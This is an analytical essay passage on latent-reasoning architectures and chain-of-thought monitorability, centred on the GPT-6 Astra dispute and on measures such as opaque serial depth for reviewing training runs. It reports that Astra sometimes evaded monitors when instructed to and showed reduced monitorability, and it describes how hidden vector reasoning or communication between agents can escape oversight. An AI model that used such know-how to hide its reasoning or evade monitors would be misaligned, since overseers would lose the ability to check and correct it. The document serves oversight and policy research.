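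The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result. That token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and another full round of calculation begins. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. The written results make up the model's chain of thought.

A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits of information, while a vector of 16,384 numbers, the size in the Sable story, could hold about 262,000 bits at 16 bits a number. A model wouldn't use all of that capacity, but the difference is why engineers want to send vectors instead of words back to the bottom of the stack.

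The narrow channel also makes written reasoning useful for safety. In July 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave two reasons why an overseer might learn something by reading a model's reasoning (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). On hard enough tasks, the model has to write its steps down because it can't complete the tasks otherwise. On easier tasks, it may write them down anyway because it tends to. The first reason is much stronger, since training can change a tendency without anyone noticing. Latent reasoning weakens the first reason because it lets a model complete more steps without writing them down.

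The paper called this opportunity fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the paper. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote it.

### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Hao and colleagues at Meta, tests the most direct alternative to reasoning in writing. A model normally turns the vector from its final layer into a word and takes that word as its next input. With the paper's method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), the model takes the vector itself as its next input. It repeats this step several times, then returns to ordinary text for the answer.

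The team trained the model in stages, using worked examples in English. At first, the model wrote out every step. At each later stage, the team replaced more of the written steps with vectors, starting from the beginning, until no written steps remained. Training depended only on how well the model predicted the remaining text, and the team did not specify what the vectors should contain.

The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for answering straight away. On logic puzzles that required planning a route through linked statements, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning, and used about 14 tokens and vectors instead of 49 tokens. Hao and colleagues found signs that a single vector could represent several possible next steps, which would let the model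 explore options without committing to one.

The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks. An earlier technique, which also removed the written steps gradually but put nothing in their place, scored 98.2% on the same puzzles, so much of the gain may have come from the staged training rather than the vectors.

Coconut is also slow to train. An ordinary transformer learns from every word of a text at once, because the whole text is available from the start. Each of Coconut's vectors depends on the one before, so the chips have to calculate them in order. This slowness may have done as much as any safety norm to preserve written reasoning.

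### Recurrent depth

A model with recurrent depth still writes words, but it does more computation before each one. It passes its vectors through the same layers several times, which makes it effectively deeper without adding parameters. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer.

The idea dates from 2018, as the machine learning author Sebastian Raschka explains in a September 2026 article on Astra. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 rounds of calculation. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 rounds.

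Geiping and colleagues tested a more flexible version in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). They trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the start, four in the middle that it repeats, and two at the end, so

rounds of calculation per token = 4 + 4 × loops

Eight loops give 36 rounds, and 64 loops give 260. The team varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever ran the model could choose the number later. According to Raschka, scores on a test of everyday sentence completion levelled off after about eight loops, while school mathematics and programming benefited from more. The model can still write a chain of thought, despite the paper's title.

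As with ParScale's streams, the operator can raise the number of loops after training, which lets the model do more hidden reasoning. A reviewer would need to know the highest number of loops the company intended to use.

Looping mainly saves the memory that holds the parameters, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much calculation as running 44 different layers once. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that compared looped and ordinary models with the same compute per token and nearly the same number of parameters. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice, which made them about 1.5 times as deep. Scaling curves fitted to models of up to 54 billion parameters suggested that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

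That is a compute multiplier of only 1.07 to 1.22, far too small to make a dangerous model fall below a compute threshold. It also suggests that a company would lose little by refusing to loop its layers, at least at a depth of two loops. It might lose more if many loops turned out to work much better than two, and a company that had already built a looped model could easily try more.

### Full-bandwidth transformers

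Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combined the two approaches. Their model writes a word at every step, as usual, but also sends the vector from the top of the stack back to the bottom along with the word. A gate merges the two:

next input = (W₁ × vector) ⊙ σ(W₂ × word)

W₁ and W₂ are grids of learned numbers, σ converts each value to a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In effect, the written word determines how much of each part of the vector gets through. Merging adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

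Wang and colleagues also found a way to avoid Coconut's slow training. They run the whole text through the model once in the ordinary way, shift the resulting vectors one place to the right, merge them with the words and run the result through the model again. Each pass processes all the words at once. About three-quarters of training uses a single pass, so a company could start from a model it had already partly trained.

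The mix of passes mattered more than the team expected. Models trained with one and two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training. Replacing 3% of the batches with three-pass batches kept the model stable for as many as 1,000 rounds of feedback. A company that copied the method at a much larger scale would be relying on a result that the team can't fully explain.

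The largest test used 1 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. The model matched or approached ordinary models that had seen roughly 1.5 times as many tokens, or twice as many when it also processed the prompt more than once. On some mathematics and programming tests it came close to models trained on up to five times as many. If 75% of batches use one pass, 22% two and 3% three, training costs about

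0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

times as much per token as usual. Dividing 1.5 and 2 by 1.28 gives a compute multiplier of about 1.2 to 1.6. Again, a compute threshold would barely notice.

The effect on oversight could be much larger. Wang and colleagues note that their method doesn't increase the number of sequential steps a model can perform while it writes, because an ordinary transformer also builds on its earlier words. But a long chain of steps in an ordinary transformer has to pass through those words, while in a full-bandwidth transformer it can pass through the vectors instead. The part of the chain that nobody can read can then grow with every token, which counting the layers would miss.

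Some of the models produced shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, with equal or better accuracy, although Raschka points out that the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions. Nobody tested whether the shorter reasoning was a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

### A new design that stayed readable

An unfamiliar architecture is not necessarily opaque. Unlike most language models, Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block until the text is finished. Between revisions it passes along both the draft and a set of vectors, so it might do a good deal of reasoning that never appears in words.

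Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this risk in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). They compared the opaque serial depth of DiffusionGemma with that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model Google based it on. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a step humans can read. If nobody could interpret the drafts and vectors, DiffusionGemma's depth would be 28.6 times that of Gemma 4. This figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, but the model usually needs 12 to 16.

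The team then tested whether the vectors contained anything that words could not express. They reduced each vector to its few most probable tokens and let the model continue. Keeping the top eight tokens at each position, or every token with a probability above 3%, preserved the model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests. Most of the likelier tokens were guesses at the final text at or near that position. If overseers can read these intermediate guesses, the opaque serial depth falls to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

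DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of monitorability, which measure how well a second model can infer things about the first model's behaviour from its reasoning. These tests matter more than the depth figure because they measure what an overseer can find out. However, the order of DiffusionGemma's reasoning is harder to follow, because it can change any word at any revision, so a later part of the text can influence an earlier one.

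Engels and colleagues warn that other latent designs may be less readable. DiffusionGemma's vectors resemble words because Google built them from the model's word predictions. A different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, might remove the resemblance. A reviewer could have calculated the figure of 28.6 from the design before training, but needed a trained model to learn that 1.1 was closer to the truth. A worrying design is therefore a reason to test a small version before training, but not necessarily a reason to refuse the run.

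### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development said the technique was recurrent depth. According to the article, this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, and the greater concern was what might happen if OpenAI or its competitors took the technique further.

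According to Hashim, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if the report was right, this might be the biggest setback for AI safety so far. Greenblatt expected that Astra still depended partly on written reasoning. The main fear was that companies would keep adding loops until their models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. Greenblatt had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

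Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". Several of the experts Kahn described worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the technique.

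Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that the company cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning. Pachocki agreed that such monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture. The reply was meant to prevent a race in which companies abandoned readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI already had.

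This number changed some people's minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but now welcomed what seemed to be only a small increase in hidden reasoning. Hashim argues that if each step of Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, the model must still write down much of its reasoning.

But the number doesn't confirm that Astra loops its layers, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit it equally well. GPT-4's depth is also not public. And if Pachocki meant the depth for each token, the number wouldn't rule out vectors passing from one token to the next, as they do in a full-bandwidth transformer. There is no report that Astra works that way, but a reviewer would have to ask whether it does.

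Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but doubts that it explains much of the model's success or makes its reasoning much harder to read. Larger models have always needed fewer words to solve a given problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, and few people would conclude from this that Sol's reasoning is much more opaque. The comparison is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as proof of a dangerous architecture. Short reasoning is still a concern for oversight, because it gives a monitor less to read whatever the cause.

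### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The system card, a longer technical document, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even monitors that could read the model's actions as well as its reasoning did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

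Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so they show what it can do but give little evidence of how often it would try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra behaved better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

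That last comparison is hard to interpret because fewer flags might mean either less misbehaviour or monitors that missed more of it, and a fall in monitorability makes the second explanation more likely. OpenAI has other evidence of better behaviour, such as tests of whether the model stays within its authorised tasks, but the drop in flags is not independent of the fall in monitorability.

OpenAI promised in the system card not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that a model was aligned. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that the company was becoming less able to rely on this kind of monitoring. According to the essay, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, which developers often have to supervise. Models have also become better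 at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

### What makes models harder to monitor

Pachocki and colleagues tested some of these explanations in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026). They examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so they used two proxies: how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can change its written reasoning when told to (controllability).

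Models with lower perplexity after pretraining and models with certain architectural changes were better at working without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Controllability has risen especially fast. OpenAI measures it by giving a model instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Astra's system card. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability was low and fell as models received more training after pretraining, but Astra's rose during reinforcement learning. Something about the training or the model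 must have changed, and an overseer relying on the March result would have expected controllability to fall.

OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and one that can follow a rule about lowercase letters may have no tendency to hide anything. The measures test whether a model has to be open with its overseers more than whether it is open. That is still the right thing to measure for a safeguard that has to work even when a model behaves worse than its developers hoped.

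Other evidence also suggests a broad trend. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reported in December that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the forum author draganover collected evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to work without written reasoning, and argued that architectural changes can add to the effect.

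If pretraining matters this much, a novelty trigger would miss an important cause. A company can lower perplexity with better data or a bigger run of a familiar kind, and the resulting model might be just as hard to monitor as one with a new architecture. The perplexity limits that OpenAI has since proposed would be more likely to catch such a model. But OpenAI's study also found that some architectural changes have an effect of their own, so its results don't support ignoring architecture.

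Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the causes in Astra's case, because the company changed the model's pretraining, its reinforcement learning and reportedly its architecture at about the same time. The cleanest test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and compare how well monitors could follow them. OpenAI could do this at a small scale, and a review before training would be a good time to ask for it.

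### Who knew about the design, and which rules applied

An anonymous source gave the first public account of Astra's design two days before release, when training was essentially over. Kahn reported that OpenAI researchers criticised the article and said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Someone at the company had therefore weighed the risk when choosing the design. But OpenAI published no review, and Raschka noted later in September that the company had not officially confirmed the architecture.

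AISI tested Astra before release and found it much better than earlier GPT models at solving mathematics problems without written reasoning. The institute had too little time to finish testing how well monitors could follow the model when it used tools, and it warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. The tests could reveal a change in behaviour, but they came too late to influence the architecture.

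European regulators had a right to some information. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that the code of practice requires signatories to file the kind of monitorability report requested in the 2025 paper with the AI Office. OpenAI had signed the code. But companies file the report when a model reaches the market, and no European rule requires them to describe the model's architecture before they start training it.

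The compute threshold almost certainly covered Astra. Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI was training it on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for that generation, the training run would pass even the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. The law therefore applied to the right model but gave nobody a reason to examine the method. California's law requires a summary of risk assessments at release, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

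OpenAI's policies worked similarly. The company put Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use, but only once there was a model to evaluate. On 28 September, almost four weeks after the release, it published its guidelines for safety cases before reinforcement learning. These do not make a new architecture a trigger for review.

The closest thing to a rule was voluntary guidance from the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) had warned in January that future development choices could easily destroy the value of written reasoning, and recommended that companies develop and publish tests of it. OpenAI published such tests for Astra, but outsiders still can't easily compare companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to report, and found that none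 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

A novelty trigger would probably have applied to Astra if it covered methods untested at that scale. It might not have applied if it covered only new ideas, since looped transformers were eight years old and small companies had already released some. The review could have established the depth of the design before training, and OpenAI could then have given the public or a regulator the figure that Pachocki later posted online. Much of the alarm in September came from not knowing that figure. It is less clear whether the review would have predicted the fall in monitorability, since OpenAI attributes it to other changes. Reviewers who looked only at the loops might have approved the run and missed the larger problem.

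Dean Ball of OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the dispute, arguing that legislation should let independent experts examine companies' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) go further, arguing that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

### Was written reasoning ever a dependable safeguard?

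Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks the concern over Astra rested on a mistaken premise. He argued that written reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and that any strategy that depends on keeping it readable will eventually fail. In his view, making readable reasoning a principle could even do harm by leading people to keep trusting a technique that won't last.

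Part of this view is well founded. A chain of thought is text that a model produces on the way to an answer, and it may not describe everything that led to the answer. The Frontier Model Forum treats monitoring this text as one layer of protection among several, partly because highly advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. The trend in OpenAI's results suggests that this protection is weakening even at companies that try to preserve it.

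Yet it has worked well enough to be worth keeping for now. Hashim notes that it helped OpenAI catch misaligned behaviour while training a model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who studies models' internal workings, called written reasoning the best tool available now. Nanda was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but was worried about a gradual move towards many loops.

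Achiam's argument is more relevant to what a review should examine than to whether to hold one. If reviewers only checked that a new model would still write out its reasoning, they might approve a design whose reasoning was readable but uninformative. They would do better to ask what methods the company would use to detect misbehaviour, and whether each still worked on the new architecture. Detectors that read a model's internal activity might replace some of what written reasoning now provides, but Greenblatt doubts that strong, working versions will exist within a year.

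Training might also restore some of the monitorability that companies have lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and all three improved. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was still intact. These were research models, and a company would need to check that the gains lasted under the heavy reinforcement learning that leading models receive. The method is untested at the scale of a leading model, so a novelty trigger would require a review of its first use there, as it would for the techniques the method is meant to counteract.

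## Measuring novelty before a run starts

A novelty trigger depends on someone deciding, before training, whether a method is new enough to need a review. At that stage the only evidence is the plan for the run and perhaps some small trial runs. Reviewers could calculate how much reasoning the architecture would let a model do out of sight, and there are two versions of that calculation. They could also measure the efficiency gain in trial runs, check the plan against a list of named methods, or compare it with the last recipe that passed a review. These five measures can give different answers for the same run, so it helps to try them on three cases:

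- ParScale with eight parallel streams
- recurrent depth, with a block of layers that runs four times
- a new reinforcement learning reward on an unchanged architecture

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains how to calculate opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between steps that humans can read. The method breaks a network down into a circuit of very simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. Counting layers would be easier, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and some layers do more computation than others.

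Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three levels of depth, because a chip can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Combining n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. A model can therefore do many calculations in parallel without becoming much deeper.

Strictly, the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition limits the circuit's size, since otherwise a giant table of every possible answer would count as a shallow circuit. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit:

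1. Mark the steps that humans can read, such as the prompt and each written token.
2. Start at a readable step and follow every path of calculation from it, adding up the depth of each operation.
3. End a path when it reaches another readable step.
4. Repeat for every readable step and take the longest path.

Their smallest example has one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input and applies a simple function, which takes two levels. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 levels. The output multiplies and adds, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 levels. The total is nine levels.

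They applied the same method to Google's Gemma 3 models, first by hand and then with a program, using the longest text each model can process:

| Model | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program overestimates by 27–29% because it misses some shortcuts, but it takes seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours. It also needs only the code for the architecture, so a company could run it before training.

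The figures are less reliable for comparing different kinds of architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token, and inferred that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But for Gemma 4, Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version and only 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter version. The mixture-of-experts version may really be deeper, or the program may have missed more shortcuts in it, so a reviewer would have to check by hand.

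Deciding what counts as readable matters far more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests for an intermediate step. The first is whether an overseer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone, which requires a trained model. The second is whether training pushed the step to imitate human writing, with few competing incentives, which a reviewer can partly judge in advance. If a company and a regulator disagreed about whether DiffusionGemma's intermediate steps were readable, they could run the same program on it and get results that differ by a factor of 26.

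### NLS depth

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has proposed a rule for making that decision before training. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated" depth. A step counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- **It started out as natural language.** Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that step. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
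- **Its range of outputs has not grown.** The step can produce only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few with an obvious function, such as marking the end of a text. Coconut's vectors fail this condition.
- **The model still treats the output as the same kind of data.** Developers have not retrained it to use words as a code for something else, such as its own internal numbers.

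Sheffield and colleagues add a safeguard that mostly follows from these conditions. The training algorithm must not backpropagate errors through the step and adjust what the step represents to suit later layers. Choosing a single token interrupts backpropagation in an ordinary language model, but nothing interrupts it in Coconut, so the vectors can drift towards whatever is most useful to the model.

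Reviewers can check all this from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment settings, such as the maximum number of loops.

NLS depth also allows more powerful operations in the circuit. Each can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and the circuit can contain up to 10²⁶ of them. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues calculated the depth by hand. The model has 22 layers that look back over the last 512 tokens and four that look at the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens. Each of the 22 adds 73 levels: 45 for attention, which combines information from different tokens, and 28 for the calculations on each token. Each of the other four adds 79, because combining more tokens takes six more levels. Choosing the output token adds 32:

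22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The earlier method gave 4,490 for the same model, so the raw number means little on its own. Redwood recommends that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both calculated the same way. A company could then disclose the figure without revealing its architecture.

For an ordinary transformer, a simpler formula comes close:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

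L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, about 1% above the detailed count.

Depth has grown slowly under the familiar design. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Among open models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use for each token. If that number rises with the square root of training compute, as standard scaling laws recommend, depth rises with the eighth root of compute. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so

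annual growth in depth = 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

At that rate, depth doubles about every three and a half years. A full-bandwidth transformer would break the trend immediately, because its vectors carry the hidden chain from each token to the next. A version the size of Gemma 3 1B would reach a depth of nearly 2 million after 1,000 tokens, more than 100 times that of the deepest open model, so reviewers would not need a precise threshold to notice the jump.

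Smaller jumps are harder to judge. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Jakub Pachocki's assurance that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" might still allow a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been no deeper than GPT-4. Depth may also be a poor guide to what a model can do without writing out its working. In an outside test of simple arithmetic with no written working, Astra managed chains of calculations about three times as long as other OpenAI models could. The test doesn't show whether extra depth, better training or something else made the difference.

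The measure can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalising step many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 200 levels per layer, or 12,200 in all. Each repetition works on just 16 numbers and contains nothing the model has learned, so it couldn't hide any planning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this as a flaw in their definition. A company could justify an exception by disclosing how little calculation the step involves. Kimi-K3, another open model, is a less clear case because its high depth comes from an unusual form of attention that Redwood considers somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from extra layers.

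DiffusionGemma counts as a high-depth model under this rule, even though Engels and colleagues could translate most of its vectors into words. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that this kind of translation will keep working as models grow. The rule also couldn't take the translation into account, because nobody could test it until after training. A rule that reviewers can apply before training will sometimes flag a design that turns out to be readable, but the extra work may be no more than a review and a small trial model.

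### The compute multiplier in trial runs

The compute multiplier is the natural measure for finding efficient runs below a compute threshold. Engineers train one series of small models with the familiar method and a second series with the new one, then compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran this kind of comparison for recurrent depth. They trained 116 models with up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Every model did 20 rounds of calculation per token, but the looped models got there by running a smaller block of layers two, four or eight times. The team fitted a scaling law in which

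effective parameters = N₁ + r^φ × N₂

N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. φ measures how useful each repeat is, where 0 means useless and 1 means as useful as a set of new layers. The best fit was φ = 0.46, so running a block four times is as useful as having 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 blocks but takes as much compute as four.

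A looped model with 410 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion. With the same number of tokens, its compute multiplier is about 580 ÷ 1,000 = 0.58. This design would therefore not set off a trigger based on efficiency gains, even if the company planned to run far more loops when people used the model.

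The multiplier also depends heavily on the details. In the SMELT experiments, which kept the number of parameters nearly the same, it was 1.07 to 1.22 for two loops. When Schwethelm and colleagues added a second channel to carry information between loops, φ rose to 0.65. A common shortcut that trains the model only through its last few loops lowered φ to 0.38. The shortcut still reduced the loss for a given amount of compute because it saved enough compute to train on more text, which hid the fact that each loop had become less useful.

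A reviewer would therefore need trial runs of the exact design, but these take little compute. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that about 20 runs, totaling 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, are enough to measure φ for one variant. That is 1/200,000 of the European threshold. Anyone worried about hidden reasoning would also want to know whether loops help with reasoning, but Schwethelm and colleagues' models were too small to show this, since scores on math word problems varied as much from run to run as between designs.

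### A list of named methods

A rule could simply name the methods that require a review. An appendix to Redwood's paper could serve as a first draft, since it sorts techniques by how much they increase NLS depth:

- **Little or no increase:** letting a model edit its earlier text, passing only tokens between the drafts of a diffusion model, or training a model to do several written steps at once in its head.
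- **Moderate increase:** looping layers a few times, or using Mamba or DeltaNet layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token.
- **Large increase:** feeding vectors back as Coconut does, inventing tokens with no human meaning, blending several possible tokens into one input, storing memories as vectors, or changing the model's own parameters repeatedly while it works on an answer.

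A list is easy to apply, but it would treat very different designs alike if they shared a name such as "looped transformers". A model that loops twice may be no deeper than an ordinary large model. But Geiping and colleagues' paper on recurrent depth describes a variant in which the early loops for one token can read results from later loops for previous tokens, so the hidden chain grows with the length of the text, as it does in a full-bandwidth transformer.

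A list also can't include a method that nobody outside the company has heard of. It would have covered the looping reported in Astra, but not a secret technique like the fictional Galvanic's. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to prefer architectures that need written reasoning avoids this problem, because it describes a property instead of naming methods. The advice applies only until tools for reading a model's internal activity provide similar insight. A rule based on that property would cover designs that don't exist yet, but a reviewer would still have to calculate depth to decide whether each design had it.

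Some researchers would rather test the trained model than judge its architecture in advance. The opening post of a forum discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, proposes that a company could use a model internally only if monitors still caught it when testers pushed it to carry out sophisticated sabotage. The company could use any monitoring technique, so an opaque design would pass if the company had found another way to oversee it.

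A reply in the same discussion argues that this test comes too late. By then many people have worked hard on the model and want to use it, and retraining it with a different architecture would be enormously expensive, so they would be tempted to dispute the test or make a partial repair. The harm might also appear only gradually, as each generation of the new architecture got better at reasoning without writing. The test's proposer answered that a company is more likely to drop a design once there is clear evidence against it. Both arguments are plausible, and they are compatible if the architecture triggers a review before training and the test results from the trained model determine how the company may use it.

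### A change log

Reviewers would use a change log to compare a planned run with the last recipe they approved. The log would have to cover the architecture, data, training algorithm and rewards, any models that supplied training examples, and deployment settings such as the maximum number of loops or parallel streams. It would list every difference and mark those that nobody had tried at the planned scale.

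Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends sharing evidence about monitorability regularly, and potentially whenever a new architecture or training method produces a near-frontier model with much greater depth. A footnote suggests that any "qualitatively new" technique for increasing depth could also be a trigger. A change log would extend this trigger to changes that don't affect depth, and apply it before the run.

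Measured novelty depends on the baseline. Suppose a company makes each new model 20% deeper than the last, and a review is compulsory when depth doubles. If reviewers compare each model only with its predecessor, they never see a change above 20%. If they compare it with the last recipe they reviewed, the fourth new model requires a review, because it is 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 times as deep.

A log can include almost anything, but someone still has to decide which changes matter, because engineers alter hundreds of settings between runs and reviewing each one would be impractical. A log also doesn't show whether a change was dangerous, so reviewers would still need depth calculations and trial runs to sort the entries.

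### The three cases

The table applies all five measures to the three cases. A depth of 1 means no change from the ordinary model.

| Measure | ParScale, eight streams | Recurrent depth, four loops | New reward, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | About 1 | 1 to 3.4 | 1 |
| NLS depth | About 1 | 1 to 3.4 | 1 |
| Compute multiplier | 0.23, or about 1.6 if added late | About 0.6 in one design | Unknown without a trial run |
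| List of methods | Flagged only if someone listed it | Flagged | Probably not flagged |
| Change log | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

ParScale's streams run side by side, so they add almost no depth. Merging eight of them adds three levels for the sum and perhaps a few dozen for the small network that sets the weights, while the rest of the model has thousands. By Chen and colleagues' fitted law for code, the compute multiplier is 1.82 ÷ 8 = 0.23 if the company uses eight streams throughout training, and about 1.6 if it adds them only for a short final stage. Even a multiplier of 1.6 is probably too small to require a review, and ParScale as tested so far may not warrant one.

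Parallelism would be a greater concern if many agents exchanged vectors instead of text. Redwood warns that agents could share parts of their internal state in worrying ways with only a small increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also counting the total computation in any group of models that interact without readable text. Under this measure, 10,000 agents sharing vectors would count as one very large opaque system. OpenAI's agents would not, because they exchanged written messages.

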